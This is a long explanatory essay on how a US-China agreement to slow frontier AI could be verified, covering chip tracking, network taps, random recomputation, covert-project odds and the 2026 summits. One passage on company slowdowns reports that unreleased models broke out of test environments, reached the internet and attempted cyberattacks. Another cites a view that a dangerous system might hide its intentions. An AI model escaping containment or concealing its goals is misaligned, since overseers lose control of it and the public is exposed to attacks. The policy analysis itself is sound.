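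They would need to know who makes the chips, where the chips go and what the chips compute when they get there.

### One chip from factory to data centre

Suppose TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes an AI chip for Nvidia in 2031 under Plan A. The factory has registered with the government, and auditors working for both the United States and China record its output. Nvidia may sell the chip only to a registered customer, which needs further permission to resell it. The customer installs it in a declared data centre, where inspectors can compare what arrived with what the factory sent.

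The data centre must be very secure against cyberattack. If it trains models, its operator must publish basic information, such as the size of its training runs, and someone must be able to prove that it runs the code the operator claims. Eventually, cryptographic software on the chip would let either government halt its work.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares these rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies also have to register and accept inspections. The essay's guess is that the rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30 percent a year.

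Some of this tracking already exists. According to the same essay, the Trump administration introduced rules in January 2026 as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. Chipmakers must identify their customers, show that those customers identify their own customers, and send chips to an outside laboratory that checks their performance. These rules help the US government track the chips, but a treaty would also have to let the Chinese government check the records.

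### Finding the chips that already exist

Auditors can count new chips at the factory, but many millions will already exist when a deal begins. In the scenario, as Hamamoto describes it, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (the compute of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $100 million) first publicly declare their large purchases and sales. Their suppliers do the same, so analysts in many countries can check one company's purchases against another's sales. Within a year, the count covers every company that holds more than 0.001 percent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents.

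About 1 percent of sales still can't be traced to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners took chips out of service. Analysts later find half of the missing chips in data centres they identify from satellite images. For the rest, both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

Estimates of how much compute would stay hidden vary. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent hidden. In the group's scenario, each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. The optimistic end of the group's 80 percent interval is 0.1 percent of the world's compute. All three figures come from the same group, and nobody has tried to count the world's chips in this way.

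Even a small percentage could be a lot of chips. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001 percent of the world's total, the total is 280 million, and the last half a percent is 1.4 million. At the speed MIRI's draft assumes for an H100, 1.4 million working together would reach the draft's limit for a training run, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about 12 minutes. A secret project is unlikely to have all of them, since they would probably have many owners and some would no longer work. But the calculation supports MIRI's argument that the number of hidden chips matters more than their share, and it is a reason to start counting chips well before 2029.

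### Six approaches to verification

In a RAND working paper from July 2025, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out how states could check rules on the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. They drew on 18 interviews with experts. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

- Operators describe accurately what their data centres computed.
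- The models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires, such as an acceptable result on a test for weapons risks.
- Operators have not left any large computations out of their reports.
- No country has undeclared AI data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

Baker and colleagues propose six approaches, three that use hardware and three that rely on people.

| Approach | How it works | Readiness and main weakness |
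|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Chips keep protected records of their own activity | Some versions are common, but technical problems remain and insecure chips may need replacing |
| **Network taps** | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware |
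| **Analog sensors** | Power meters and similar instruments show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did | Engineers could add them to existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems and needs separate trusted computers |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Employees report violations confidentially, with protection and incentives | Nearly ready, but success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are |
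| **Interviews** | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Simple and familiar, but some people lie well |
| **National intelligence** | Agencies use informants, cyber operations and intercepted signals | Already in use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Satellite images, financial audits and cameras in data centres could supplement these approaches.

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one approach could verify compliance alone, and that several together would make up for each other's weak points. If six independent checks each had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 88 percent of the time. The figure would be lower if the checks tended to fail together. The three that rely on people probably would fail together, because a small, loyal group is hard to expose with any of them.

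For the hardware approaches, Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to meet every technical challenge they identified, but they say cheaters could probably get around the devices until engineers make substantial progress. They also warn that a rule can be easy to verify and still miss its purpose. Inspectors might prove that a company trained a model within the compute limit but not learn whether the model was dangerous.

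### Checking what a data centre computes

A data centre performs too many computations to check them all. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* (2026) therefore proposes random checks. Network taps record the traffic, and the operator commits to a record of the work before learning which parts inspectors will examine. The inspectors pick a few computations at random, and a computer with no outside connection repeats them. If the results differ from the record, the operator has to explain why. The same records could show whether chips were training a model or only running one, and whether the model was approved.

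Inspectors could detect large-scale cheating by repeating a small random sample of computations. One reader who wrote technical notes on Plan A imagined a checking computer with 1 percent of a data centre's compute. If it needed ten times as much compute as the original chips for each job, it could repeat one computation in every 1,000. If an operator falsified *n* records, the chance that all of them would go undetected is 0.999ⁿ. That is 37 percent for 1,000 false records but only 0.7 percent for 5,000. If the rules also limited the size of each computation, nobody could fit much training into a few thousand computations.

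Inspectors would still need a reliable way to tell from a program whether it trains a model or only runs one. A company might also object that a checking computer its rival trusts could leak its methods or its customers' conversations. Cryptographic zero-knowledge proofs could show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, but in the reader's small test, producing such a proof took over a million times as much computing as the step it proved. Random sampling might make this practical, because inspectors would request very few proofs. For now, the system overview treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback that is not yet mature.

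Plan A also has a cruder method for its first stage, when data centres may run models but not train them. Engineers would remove the fast internal network that training relies on and limit the speed of the remaining network. Running a model for customers needs little communication between racks of chips, while ordinary training needs a great deal. At 10 megabytes per second, a rack would take more than a day to send one full update of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter. It is uncertain how much this would slow frontier training, since companies have had little reason to train models over such slow connections.

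Engineers have begun to build the devices. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from August 2026, describes a pilot in which the company attaches network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of their computations. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its results, including the failures. Amodo has an interest in the success of the devices it builds, so the results from Lucid's site may be the better guide to whether they can withstand a hostile government.

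The problems are practical. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya asks whether the light signal in a data centre's cables would stay strong enough after a tap splits it, and whether factories could make enough secure taps in time. Another device would wipe a rack's memory and prove it had done so, which would stop a forbidden model from building up there. According to the reader, an early test by Amodo took about 24 hours per rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. One of the scenario's authors thinks a different design could cut the time to less than an hour.

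### How much could inspectors do today?

Experts disagree about whether a slowdown has to wait for this equipment. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) says it doesn't, and proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies. Inspectors could enter data centres, question employees and read internal messages, code and records of experiments, but could not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records for their own use, and AI could help inspectors search them.

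Inspectors with this access could check compliance with quite detailed rules. They could look at the jobs that use the most compute and see whether AIs were improving other AIs without supervision. They could also limit how long AIs work on their own, or examine the data a company uses to improve a model after its main training run. To look for hidden projects, governments would compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips in declared data centres, then check satellite images and electricity use.

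A July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, was more cautious. It rated how well states could verify five kinds of agreement now and after five years of serious effort. States could already verify a project to which they all contributed resources. They could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years. The report rated a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies "no" for now and "maybe" after five years. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify by then, because armed forces would not want outsiders to examine the weapons.

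The two positions differ mainly in how much secrecy they try to protect. Harack and colleagues deliberately made the pessimistic assumptions that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might also have to cover. Their solution combines simple verification devices in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have checked and that can analyse private information without revealing it.

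AI Frontiers accepts that inspectors would learn trade secrets, but argues that spies can steal most of them anyway, so inspection would change little. This argument is more convincing for a company's training methods than for military work. The article cites the American and Soviet inspectors who counted warheads in each other's bases, but they didn't need to read a warhead's design to count it. Inspectors of a whole lab would read almost everything. Human inspectors could probably verify a slowdown today if both governments accepted that exposure. Otherwise, the governments would have to wait for the devices.

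Estimates of how long the technology will take range from one to five years. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations developing it, expects one to two years. Harack and colleagues write that rules for data centres could become verifiable "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort. Baker and colleagues give no date. These groups are not fully independent, since Miles Brundage co-wrote both reports from July 2025, and Aaron Scher, who led MIRI's draft treaty, contributed to the Oxford one.

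The expected cost is small. According to 80,000 Hours, the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and equipping each new data centre would add 0.1 to 1 percent to its price, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data centre. Time is a bigger problem. In the scenario, the two sides fit devices to each other's data centres during 2029. If the devices take two years to develop, work has to begin by 2027, before either government has agreed to anything. If it starts later, the halt would have to last longer or rely on human inspectors.

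### Could a secret project succeed?

Inspectors can watch declared data centres closely and still miss an undeclared one. The AI Futures Project has modelled whether a covert project could develop top-expert AI, and one of the scenario's authors summarised the results in reply to a reader. Even if the government prepared well and diverted chips before the deal began, the covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had at that point. The author estimated a chance of about 10 percent that it would reach top-expert AI undetected before 2040, and a chance of about 50 percent that the deal would dissolve or weaken badly in that time.

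The result depends on how long the project takes and how likely investigators are to discover it each year. A simple calculation, much cruder than the team's model, shows how the two interact. If investigators have the same chance of finding the project every year, its chance of staying hidden until it succeeds is:

| Yearly chance of discovery | Project needs 5 years | Project needs 10 years | Project needs 15 years |
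|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 59 percent | 35 percent | 21 percent |
| 20 percent | 33 percent | 11 percent | 4 percent |
| 30 percent | 17 percent | 3 percent | 0.5 percent |

A 10 percent chance of success would fit a project that takes ten years and has a one in five chance of being discovered each year. If the project took only five years, its chance of success would triple. Hidden chips, leaked algorithms and good researchers shorten the time needed. Defectors, spies, unusual electricity use and the many people a large project needs make discovery more likely.

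It also matters whether a secret project could get help from the legal top-expert AIs of the mid-2030s. The author thinks it would be very hard to use them for AI research, because data centres would monitor what the models do. If that monitoring were weak, the project could have far more AI researchers than its own chips could run.

The model could also be wrong about sudden breakthroughs. A reader asked whether it allowed for a new kind of AI, closer to the human brain, that needed much less compute. The author answered that such leaps seem rare and that people have long tried to copy the brain without success. The author would worry more if there were reason to expect Plan A to greatly increase the effort put into such discoveries. It may do so, since it would put vast numbers of expert-level AIs to work on research. Regulators would watch that research, but the plan's rules would make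 most of the results public.

The AI Futures Project says in its suggestions for further research that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. The 10 percent figure is best read as a summary of those judgements. No government has yet run an exercise in which one team hides a large cluster and another looks for it, though one could do so long before a treaty.

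### Better algorithms help the cheater

A secret project could become more dangerous as algorithms improve, even if it never obtained another chip. The next table shows how long it would take a project with a thirtieth of the leading laboratories' pre-deal compute to match what those laboratories could train at that time.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years to make up for 30 times less compute |
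|---|---|
| 3 times as efficient | 3 |
| 2 times | 5 |
| 1.5 times | 8 |
| 1.25 times | 15 |

The first row uses the estimate in MIRI's draft. At that rate the 30-fold handicap would last only about three years. Matching the old frontier would not yet give the project top-expert AI, and some of its chips would wear out in the meantime. Forethought also found that many improvements work best in very large training runs, which suggests that a small project would gain less than the leaders did. Even so, chip tracking can't sustain a ten-year deal unless algorithms improve much more slowly than they do now.

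Limits on research are harder to verify than limits on chips. Baker and colleagues deal only with computations that occupy thousands of chips for months, while a researcher might test a promising idea on far fewer. A paper from 2026 lists 28 possible ways to verify restrictions on AI research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. Proposals that hold algorithms back by making chips scarce therefore have an advantage. MIRI's proposed ban on research would depend much more on employees willing to report their colleagues.

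### Phones and home computers

If governments control AI chips, someone might try to train a model on ordinary devices instead. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world today, and argues that even the Chinese government could not secretly enlist that many. Many small chips working together are much less useful than their combined speed suggests, because they have little memory and exchange data slowly. The largest successful training run on scattered hardware has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than phones.

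The margin could shrink if the world made many more devices. Plan A suggests acting if production of consumer hardware seems likely to roughly double, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Governments could then extend cap-and-trade to these devices, or manufacturers could redesign consumer chips so they can't train AI. People would keep the phones and laptops they already had.

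Better algorithms have the same effect as more devices. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, after three years the same model would need only 0.2 to 0.4 percent of today's phones and computers. That model would match a 2026 frontier model, and more dangerous ones would probably need far more compute. Home computers are therefore a minor risk at the start of a deal, but the risk would grow quickly if governments failed to slow algorithmic progress.

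### Evidence that officials explain away

One critic of Plan A argues that the plan makes deception hard to hide but still relies on people to interpret the evidence, such as by deciding whether missing compute is a bookkeeping error or part of a covert project. The critic notes that in the scenario's own examples of failure, the monitoring often works, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee, or leaders approve a weak safety argument because they want to believe it.

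Even honest officials could dismiss a real violation. Suppose one of 1,000 declared data centres is cheating, and a yearly inspection catches a cheater 90 percent of the time and wrongly accuses an honest data centre 1 percent of the time. Inspectors would raise about 11 alarms a year, of which about ten would be false. An official who dismissed every alarm as a mistake would be right more than 90 percent of the time, and would probably grow more confident with each dismissal.

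A second check helps a great deal. If inspectors rechecked each suspicious site with an independent, equally accurate test, about 89 percent of the data centres that failed both would be cheating. A treaty could make the second inspection automatic, so that nobody had to accuse a rival or defend a suspicion first. The six approaches would be useful here because they can supply different kinds of evidence, whereas repeating the same test might only repeat the same error.

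The critic's argument is weaker when the suspect is a foreign rival, because China and the United States would each have strong reason to take signs of the other's cheating seriously. Either might still keep quiet to save a deal it valued or to protect a spy. But under Plan A the declarations and most research records would be public, so an official who wanted to ignore a discrepancy would have to persuade analysts in other countries to ignore it too.

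Governments are more likely to explain away problems at home, where the company under suspicion may be a national champion and the question may be whether its model is safe, which chip counts don't show. The critic would ask officials to commit in advance to telling the truth when doing so is damaging and to admitting their mistakes. Published rules, set before the deal begins, would be more reliable. They would specify which findings trigger a second inspection and which stop a training run, so officials would have to break a rule to dismiss the evidence.

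## Would Washington and Beijing agree?

Verification is useful only if the two rival governments have an agreement to verify. In late 2026 American and Chinese leaders were discussing AI risks in person, but nothing they had announced limited frontier development in either country.

### What a deal requires

Plan A and MIRI's draft treaty rest on conditions that their authors partly state and partly take for granted. Four matter most:

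- Leaders in both countries believe that racing could end in disaster for their own side.
- Inspectors can check compliance by the time the limits take effect.
- So few companies make advanced AI chips that governments can control the supply.
- Both governments prefer the terms of the deal to racing.

The third condition is the closest to being met, but that may not last. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200. China has ordered few because it is building its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. Once Chinese factories catch up, a deal will depend on Beijing policing its own manufacturers, and Washington will have less to offer or withhold. Verification equipment may take one to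 five years to develop, so it could be ready for a 2029 deal if work starts soon.

The first condition is further from being met. President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). President Xi Jinping said later that month that AI must always stay under human control. A leader can say that sincerely without believing that superintelligence is near or that anyone should slow down to keep control of it.

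### How belief in the danger makes room for a deal

An example with invented numbers shows how the first and fourth conditions are connected. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a sole winner, and a verified deal has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. A deal that splits the prize equally is worth 45 to each side. A 90–10 split that preserves an American lead is worth 81 to the United States and 9 to China. If racing has a 60 percent chance of catastrophe, it is worth 40 times a side's chance of winning to that side. If racing is no more dangerous than a deal, it is worth 90 times that chance.

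| What both governments believe | Racing is worth (US, China) | Equal deal (45, 45) | Deal that preserves the American lead (81, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing is very dangerous, and China has a 20 percent chance of winning | 32, 8 | Both gain | Both gain, China only slightly |
| Racing is very dangerous, and the chances are even | 20, 20 | Both gain | China refuses |
| Racing is no more dangerous than a deal, and China has a 20 percent chance | 72, 18 | The US refuses | China refuses |
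| Racing is no more dangerous than a deal, and the chances are even | 45, 45 | Nobody gains | China refuses |

In the last two rows, no other split would work either. Racing and a deal both give the two governments a combined 90, so one can gain only what the other loses. In the first two rows, a deal adds 50 to the total by avoiding a catastrophe, and the governments can bargain over how to share that gain.

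If both governments believe the danger is that great, both can prefer an equal deal even if they disagree about who is ahead. A side certain of victory would still value racing at only 40, compared with 45 for an equal deal. But a United States that gave itself an 80 percent chance of winning would accept an equal split only if it put the risk of catastrophe from racing above about 44 percent. If it put the risk at 10 or 20 percent, it would be alarmed but still prefer to race, unless China accepted a smaller share.

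### Would China want a tie?

*AI 2040* expects China to be easier to persuade than the United States. In its scenario, the United States has a large lead in both AI capability and compute in 2029, and the compute would widen the capability lead. China's motive for agreeing, according to the scenario, is that "the more powerful AI gets, the scarier it will be to fall behind." Without a deal, China would lose the race and most of its power, whereas a verified slowdown would give it something like a tie.

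One critic, in an exchange with the AI Futures Project, doubts that Chinese leaders will see their position this way. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and isn't sure whether it will grow or shrink. China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial and humanoid robots, drones, older kinds of chips and much else that an AI-driven economy would need. Even if the American lead lasted, AI might not advance fast enough for an eight-month lead to bring dominance, and if it did, Beijing might not notice in time. The critic finds it hard to imagine that a confident, rising power would decide within a few years that only one of the most intrusive agreements in history could save it.

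One of the scenario's authors conceded most of this. If China caught up, or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, the argument that it would want a deal would be much weaker. The author added that the United States would then have more reason to want one, since the side falling behind usually does. This is a fair reply if the balance shifts, but it doesn't cover a stalemate in which each government expects to win. Neither would then fear losing, so only a shared fear of catastrophe would bring them together.

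China might also refuse a deal it considered necessary if the terms kept it permanently behind, as in the second row of the table. Plan A partly meets this objection, because the American share of the world's compute shrinks over time and the ceiling on capability is the same for everyone. Current American policy strengthens the objection. On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. After the meeting, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wants both safety talks and permanent superiority.

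### Would the United States give up its lead?

The more generous the terms are to China, the more the United States has to give up. Kokotajlo compares the US position to that of a leading nuclear power that accepts limits on itself to get a non-proliferation treaty. In the interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he argues that Americans who care about their democracy should want a deal for their own protection, because superintelligence would be extremely effective for winning domestic political struggles. This reason for restraint didn't exist with nuclear weapons, since no president could become dictator of the United States by threatening to bomb American cities.

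This argument should appeal to voters, to Congress and to any company that doesn't expect to come first. It is weakest for the president, who would have to sign the deal. A president who expected to control the winning AI would be giving up personal as well as national power. Opponents also argue that American leadership is the best protection, a view Trump and Bessent share.

Plan A's enforcement arrangement could put off both governments. Each could cripple the other's new data centres, but would lose its own by doing so. The critic in the exchange with the AI Futures Project points out that officials would be accepting a definite new vulnerability to protect against a diffuse and uncertain danger. An American official might worry that China would deliberately trigger the mutual destruction if its economy depended less on AI chips, while a Chinese official might worry about an unstable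 American president. Both governments could accept a slowdown in principle and still reject this way of enforcing it, so negotiators would probably change this part of Plan A first.

### Routes from current politics

In *AI 2040*, the deal comes about because several jumps in AI capabilities frighten people. AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the new president reaches an agreement with China in 2029. This route doesn't depend on Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, changing his mind, but it may come too late. Kokotajlo's own median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, so he thinks it about as likely as not that an intelligence explosion will be under way, or ready to start, before the new president takes office.

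MIRI would introduce its agreement in stages because the political will for all of it doesn't exist yet. Its advice to build an "off switch" before agreeing to use it suggests that governments would first find out where the chips are and set up the legal power and technical means to stop dangerous development, then decide on a halt later. They could justify those first steps on ordinary national security grounds, without accepting MIRI's view of extinction risk. But building the switch doesn't make a government more willing to use it, and MIRI's limit on training runs would require leaders to stop work that their own companies are already doing.

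Since publishing the scenario, Kokotajlo has come to prefer a third route, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match the rules. As a first step, regulators could require AI companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and no more than 20 percent for research and development. He also favours chip tracking, whistleblower protection and more AI expertise inside government. The United States could adopt all of these measures without China's consent.

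The risk is that China declines to join the slowdown and overtakes the United States. Kokotajlo believes that Chinese progress piggybacks on American progress. If the United States has a six-month lead and halves its pace, how soon China could overtake it depends on how far he is right.

| Effect on China's pace | Time until China catches up |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Falls by a quarter | 24 months |
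| Falls by half | Never |

A year is a short time to negotiate an arms control treaty, but two years might be enough if the verification equipment already existed. The invitation would be more credible than a promise, because Chinese officials could see American companies already following the limits. But a United States that had already slowed down would have less to offer in a negotiation, and China might prefer to benefit from the slower American pace without giving anything in return.

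Kokotajlo thinks an agreement would look more like the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War than like a conventional treaty, in which two governments sign a document and then check on each other. The Soviet Union had worked with Nazi Germany and attacked Poland and Finland, but American and Soviet staffs were soon planning campaigns and exchanging supplies. They did so without trusting each other, and Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project. In Plan A, hundreds of officials on each side would be in similarly constant contact.

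The comparison shows that deeply hostile countries can cooperate closely, but an enemy that had already attacked both countries made that cooperation possible. Washington and Beijing have no such proof that AI threatens them both, and Kokotajlo himself expects that a dangerous system might hide its intentions until it is too late to respond.

### Trade restrictions as leverage

If Chinese leaders can't be persuaded that racing is dangerous, the United States could try economic pressure. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026) that China will never accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington should offer a deal that binds both countries, and be prepared to threaten to sharply restrict trade if Beijing refuses.

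In the earlier example, suppose Chinese leaders think a race is no more dangerous than a deal and give themselves a 60 percent chance of winning. Racing is worth 54 to them and an equal deal is worth 45. If racing would bring trade restrictions that lowered its value to China by more than 9, the deal would be the better choice, even though nobody had changed their mind about the danger. A threat could also secure unequal terms, but more unequal terms would require a larger threat. In the table's second row, China would accept a deal that preserved the American lead only if the threatened loss were more than 11.

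The threat has to be believable, and the two countries' trade relations in 2026 suggest that this would be difficult, because restrictions hurt both sides. Bessent says the United States wants to reduce its risks from trade with China without separating the two economies. China has leverage because American companies need its rare earths, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the dispute over their supply was still unresolved after Shenzhen. The two governments were preparing to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods on each side. If Trump threatened to raise tariffs instead, American farmers, for whom he was asking Xi to do more, would be among the first to suffer.

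Chips give the United States less leverage than it may seem, because it already withholds its best ones from China and so can't threaten to start. It could offer to sell them on condition that they went into inspected data centres. That would fit Plan A well but would mean reversing the policy it tightened in November.

A country that joined under pressure would also have more reason to cheat than one that was persuaded. If China signed only to avoid a trade war and still thought racing was safe, it would want to race in secret or leave as soon as it could withstand the trade war. A coerced deal therefore needs better verification, and the threat has to last as long as the deal does.

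Bargaining over trade and AI together would at least need no new institutions. China's vice-premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead the trade negotiations, also led the first AI dialogue between the two governments, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. But a quarrel over soybeans or tariffs could then interrupt the AI talks.

### The talks of 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that the talks would serve American security by giving Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). That gives a sceptical administration a reason to take part, but it is unlikely to make Beijing more open.

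He Lifeng and Bessent held the first session in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced several points of consensus on trade from that round, such as tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment. On AI, the ministry reported only that the session had taken place.

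Xi then visited Washington. Before the two leaders met on September 24, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but it did produce a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what a government would have to disclose.

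"Super intelligence" in the dialogue's name is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the two governments are discussing systems far beyond human ability. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese State Council announced the same arrangement a day later as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

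Chinese expectations for the next session, due in November, were more specific than the announcement. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, spoke to people close to the negotiations. It reported that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to take up concrete questions in November. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces its list of topics:

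- how to classify AI risks, and what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
- which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't
- how to give China a full part in the discussion and let more countries be heard

The second topic includes a penalty for failing to report an escaped model. That is closer to enforcement than anything in the American description of the talks, but a reporting duty is still very different from a limit on training.

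Setting out the American aims on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

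Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", BigGo Finance reports. On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. The dispute over chip exports remained open, as Ng wrote in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

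The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen did not replace the working session of the AI dialogue. On November 24, the caption to a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described that session as planned for November. In the article, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Even this would be a safety standard for finished models, whereas the slowdown plans would stop some models from being trained at all. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when the future of their tariff truce will also be up for discussion.

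Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their interest in AI as a source of global power makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Events in 2026 support her view. In six months the two sides went from agreeing to talk to agreeing on how to warn each other, but no step so far has required either government to slow AI development.

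### What the companies did

AI companies have gone further than their governments, at least in their public statements. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development. Sam Altman also slowed work at OpenAI and wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Salib and Goldstein note that the head of xAI joined the call. These statements followed several incidents in which powerful unreleased models broke out of their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks.

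Amodei warned in the same announcement that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. His slowdown therefore depended on American developers staying ahead, as in Plan C, where they give up some of their lead but never all of it.

ABC News reports that in the week of the Washington summit, OpenAI also called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing security concerns and threats. This proposal is close to what the two presidents agreed, and it would not limit anyone's AI development. The companies' slowdowns are voluntary, so each company can end its own whenever a competitor pulls ahead.

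A verified cap is a binding limit on frontier development that Washington and Beijing can each check in the other's country. The next table compares such a cap with the steps that governments and companies took in 2026.

| Step | What it does | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Company slowdowns, September | American companies choose to go more slowly | A common limit, outside inspection, Chinese companies |
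| US-China dialogue | Officials discuss risks and exchange testing methods | Any limit on development |
| Incident channel | Each government can warn the other | A definition of an incident, a duty to report, any limit |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Humans take part in major military decisions | A means of checking, and any limit on what companies build |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Both presidents favour having some | A definition |

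None of these steps caps AI capability or compute. It would be useful for the dialogue to turn next to how to measure the pace of AI research. If officials from both countries agreed on a measure, they could later use it to set a limit, and Trump could accept the measure without accepting a limit.

### The authors' own odds

*AI 2040* puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. This estimate dates from July 2026, before the company slowdowns and the summits in Washington and Shenzhen.

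We can use the four conditions at the start of this section to check whether the range is reasonable. If they were independent and each had an even chance of being met in time, the chance of meeting all four would be about 6 percent. If each had a two-in-three chance, it would be 20 percent. The range therefore fits the view that each condition is about as likely as not to be met, or a little better.

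The conditions are correlated, so a deal is somewhat more likely than multiplying their probabilities suggests. An incident that convinced both presidents of the danger would also bring money for verification and make each side more flexible about the terms. But it would have to frighten both governments and leave enough time to negotiate. The escapes in the summer of 2026, a smaller example, led the companies to slow down and probably helped create the incident channel, but they did not change Trump's view of the race with China.

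The words "something like it" also leave room for Kokotajlo's newer route. If the United States adopted rules, China later matched them, and inspections were added after that, the result might count as a version of Plan A even if no president ever announced a grand bargain. For that route, the thing to watch in the next two years is whether Congress restricts American companies before it has any promise from Beijing.

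## Who would set and change the limits?

A slowdown agreement would set only the first limit. Plan A's ceiling on capability has to rise several times before the mid-2030s, and MIRI's cap on training runs would have to fall if algorithms improved. Each change needs a decision, often about a method that nobody has used at scale, and the United States and China will sometimes disagree. The proposals can be compared by who belongs, who votes, who inspects, who can raise or lower a limit, and how disputes are resolved.

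### Plan A's Consortium

Plan A leaves decisions about the limits to the Consortium, its group of states, but gives it no voting rules. Each state regulates its own companies, so American regulators decide what OpenAI may do and Chinese regulators decide what DeepSeek may do. Because companies publish their research, each country can see what the other has allowed. According to Astral Codex Ten, each side may also send auditors to the other's licensed data centres. If one government thinks the other has allowed something dangerous, the two bargain.

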